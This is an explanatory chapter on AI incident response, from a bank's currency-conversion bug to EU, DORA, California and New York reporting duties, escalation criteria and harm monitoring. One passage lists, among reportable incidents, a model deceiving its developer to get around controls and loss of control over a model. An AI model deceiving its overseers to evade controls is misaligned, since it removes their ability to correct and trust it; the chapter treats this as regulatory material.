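At 07:00, the engineer looks for the cause by recomputing the amounts of 100 foreign payments with the training code. Every live amount is a hundredth of the correct one. An update to the currency-conversion job, released at midnight, treats euros as cents, so a €400 purchase reaches the model as €4. The data checks missed the error because €4 is an ordinary amount. Rolling back the model would not have fixed the error. According to the release records, one colleague wrote the update and another approved it, so tampering is unlikely. The credit-limit system uses the same job, so the engineer calls its owner.

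At 08:00, the engineer restores the old version of the conversion job and compares another 100 amounts, which all match. Comparing amounts confirms the fix much sooner than waiting for the share of flagged payments to recover, because the model normally flags only one or two payments an hour. The team switches off the app check, then reruns the model with the correct amounts on the roughly 330 foreign payments made since midnight. It flags about 13, which take investigators two hours to check. Retraining resumes once the stored amounts are correct.

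The team reviews the incident the following week. Fraud worth €3,600 got through before the alert. After it, the bank lost another €360 to fraud that the app check did not stop, and the check itself cost €120. Responding to the alert faster could have saved very little, but a canary release that compared amounts between the two versions would have exposed the error within minutes. The team asks the owner of the conversion job to introduce one by a set deadline.

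## Who must be told, and how soon?

After the bank's engineer found the currency error, the first person told outside the team was the owner of the credit-limit system, which relied on the same faulty job. No law required that call, but it may have prevented a second incident. Four groups may need to hear about a fault, and each can do something the others can't.

| Audience | What they need to know | What they can do |
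|---|---|---|
| People who run the system or one connected to it | What failed, since when, and what else shares the faulty part | Contain the harm and keep the evidence |
| The model's supplier, or the firms that use the model | Version, times, symptoms and affected requests | Repair the fault or switch to a fallback |
| People affected | What happened to them, in plain words | Block a card, contest a refusal, see a doctor |
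| Authorities | The harm, its likely cause and where else the system runs | Warn others, investigate, order a recall |

Colleagues should hear about an unconfirmed alert within minutes, because checking it takes little effort. A mistaken warning to a million customers does far more harm, and it makes them more likely to ignore the next one. But waiting for proof is a mistake if people can protect themselves only by acting early. For example, a cardholder who learns today that a card number has leaked can block the card, but by next month may only be able to dispute the charges.

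### What the law requires

Most of the failures described so far would trigger no AI-specific reporting duty, because these duties cover only serious harm or only the developers of the most capable models. Under the EU's AI Act, a *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system. Article 73 requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to report serious incidents.

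| Rules | What they cover | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority or the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
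| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office | The same, under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, any suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
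| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as California | 72 hours | New York State | $1 million for a first violation |

The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the fine for high-risk systems in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) and adds that authorities can also order recalls or ban a product. For general-purpose models, the Act itself requires reports only "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The limits in days come from the code of practice, which developers can choose to sign. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's deadline and fine.

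According to Sidhu and colleagues, California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition. From January, a developer covered by both laws will have to report within New York's 72 hours, so California's 15-day deadline will rarely matter.

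None of these rules covers the bank's currency error. The two state laws apply only to developers of the largest models, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud. The bank must, however, follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on computer failures at financial firms that applies whatever kind of software has failed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, at least two EU countries affected, or a cost above €100,000. The currency error lasted eight hours and cost about €4,000, far below the thresholds for duration and cost.

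DORA also requires firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause. If the conversion job failed in the same way 26 times, the total would pass €100,000. A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must also tell clients without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests. *Article 73*, by contrast, lists only authorities as recipients of a report.

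Medical devices also have their own, older reporting rules. If a device contains high-risk AI, the AI Act requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights.

### When the EU's rules take effect

*Article 73* has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until they apply, a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk, so there is nothing to report.

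Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes critics who expect companies to rush risky products to market. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that it might never apply to a hiring system sold before December 2027.

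The duties for general-purpose models already apply. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a serious incident report OpenAI filed that the Act may not have required.

### Does an alert start the clock?

Under *Article 73*, a serious incident must be reported no later than 15 days after the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of it. An incident is serious only if it has led to one of the listed harms, so an unconfirmed alert does not start the 15 days. The provider cannot use that time to wait for proof that its system caused the harm. It must report immediately once a link is reasonably likely or, after a death, as soon as it suspects one.

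Suppose a bank uses another company's model to score borrowers. On 1 March 2028, a monitor raises an alert because the approval rate in one city has fallen from 60% to 35%. The cause could be a change in who is applying, so no deadline starts. On 4 March, an analyst finds that the model has been refusing almost everyone from certain neighbourhoods. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives this kind of exclusion as an example of a reportable breach, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

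Under the draft, the bank must tell the model's provider within 24 hours, by 5 March. The 15 days end on 19 March if they start with the bank's discovery, or on 20 March if they start when the provider hears. The provider should plan for the earlier date, and can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. If the provider does not respond within 24 hours, the bank takes over its reporting duties.

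The draft also advises filing a first report when nobody can tell within the two-day limit whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible. Indirect causes count too, such as a wrong scan analysis that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that came with the draft, lists early detection of risks as one aim of reporting. That aim fits poorly with a duty to report that usually begins after someone has been harmed.

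In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Any deadline that runs from awareness or discovery favours organisations that do not look for problems. If two banks use the same faulty model and only one monitors refusals by neighbourhood, only that bank will have something to report. Article 72 of the AI Act counters this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them under a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

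During an investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft guidance gives replacing a component and changing log files as examples. A hurried rollback could also obscure the cause, which is a reason to contact the authority early and another reason to preserve the evidence first.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

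Gomez and colleagues asked whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from older rules in health, finance and other fields:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do the rules exclude this field, such as military use?
3. Is it one of a few kinds that always need escalation, such as help with a biological weapon, theft of a model's weights or loss of the developer's control?
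4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it take cooperation between countries?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems share?

They then applied these questions to ten documented incidents and varied the details to see when the result would change. Five incidents called for international coordination: a state-backed hacking campaign, a flood of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users and two Russian influence operations. Two called for sharing information, and three for no international response.

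The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. They were harder to apply to the deepfakes made with the Grok chatbot. At the peak, users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. Only the fourth question, which groups related cases, captured the total harm. California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no step for grouping cases. The EU's AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale but gives no method for adding it up.

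Even with grouping, the result depended on judgement. On the severity scale, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining scores. Gomez and colleagues still treated the combined harm as severe enough to escalate. Someone who applied the scale literally could have escalated neither case.

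In one of the three discarded cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not tell the authorities. The criteria exclude this case at the first question because the AI did not cause the shooting. They cover only harm that AI causes, not a failure to report what a monitor has found.

The exercise is a good way to find gaps, but it cannot show how often real rules miss incidents. The people who wrote the criteria also chose the ten cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They criticize the EU and California laws mainly from reading the texts, rather than testing the laws against all ten incidents.

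### Harm that has no starting date

Grouping works only for separate incidents, and some harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule requiring a report whenever such harm exists would apply every week and soon become meaningless, while one requiring a report only after a distinct event might never apply.

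Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed a limit set in advance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. They suggest three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI counts signs of a mental-health crisis, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so nobody can combine their figures.
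2. Measure continuously. The companies' published figures are single studies, not regular counts.
3. Set the tolerances, for example a sudden jump above the usual rate or a sustained rise over several months.

Suppose the tolerance for ChatGPT were 0.08%. A rise from 0.07% to that level would mean roughly 70,000 more people a week. Chance alone would move a count of 500,000 by only about 700, so almost any change would be statistically significant, just as drift tests flag harmless differences in very large samples. Regulators would therefore have to decide how much extra harm matters.

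The baseline matters just as much. If regulators accept today's rate as normal, they accept the harm to 500,000 people. Comparing each month only with the one before would miss a slow rise, as it does in drift tests. A developer could also lower its reported rate by changing the classifier that counts the conversations. Regulators would need to limit the rate itself as well as changes in it, and to have the old and new classifiers run on the same conversations after every update.

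### How low should the threshold be?

Firms have reason to report faults early because they can learn from one another. Suppose 20 firms use a model with the same hidden fault, and each has a 10% chance of finding it in any given week. A firm working alone will take ten weeks on average to find it. If all 20 share what they find, and their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find the fault and warn the others within the first week.

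Other fields already report before harm occurs. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, and aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Gomez and colleagues add that the developer is often the only one who can see a danger early and has the least reason to report it, which is an argument for making reports compulsory.

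But every report takes work, and Rao and colleagues list administrative burden among the barriers to monitoring. A report may also describe a weakness that attackers could exploit before anyone fixes it. Companies may fear that reporting will count against them in court, although act legal notes that, for general-purpose models, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

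Minor reports could also overwhelm the authorities. If 1,000 firms each ran 200 monitors and reported one false alarm per monitor per year, the authorities would receive 200,000 such reports a year. If each took an hour to read, reading them all would take about 125 people working full time. Under *Article 73*, an authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of each notification, so it could not file the reports without acting on them.

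These objections are strong if firms must report every alert, but weak if they must report only a short list of events, because those events are rare. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any confirmed harm if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Theft of a model's weights fits these conditions well. The developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next, and under California's law the theft counts only once somebody has died or been hurt.

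A very high reporting threshold can exclude serious harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both limits. Quarterly counts of lesser events and near misses, in agreed categories, would show trends with much less paperwork than individual reports and without describing each weakness.

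### Suppliers and the firms that use their models

Many firms rent a model from a supplier, so neither side sees all of a failure. Suppose a supplier releases a version that gets refund terms wrong in 1% of answers. A bank that asks it 2,000 questions a day receives 20 wrong answers, but its staff might notice only one, which would look like bad luck. If 500 firms each passed on one complaint, the supplier would have 500 in a day, all about the version it had just released.

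Often nobody passes alerts on. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers do not know how customers use their models unless those customers monitor that use and share their findings. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops were unsure what to report "up" to a supplier or "down" to a customer, and when. Some could not tell what outside applications did with their data. Legal obligations can also prevent reporting, because activity logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot share without consent, and a supplier may have promised business customers not to look at their logs.

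The EU's 2026 amendments strengthen part of this channel. The builder of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs to meet its legal duties. If a firm turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such use. Authorities can fine companies that ignore these duties, but the duties apply only from December 2027 at the earliest. The amended text also sets no deadline for telling a customer about a new fault.

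Firms therefore have to set that deadline in the contract. The bank could require its supplier to announce every new version in advance and to report a confirmed fault within a day. The report would include the fault's start and end times and the ID numbers of the affected requests. With those numbers, the bank can find the wrong answers in its own records and correct them with the customers who received them, without the supplier having to read any conversations.
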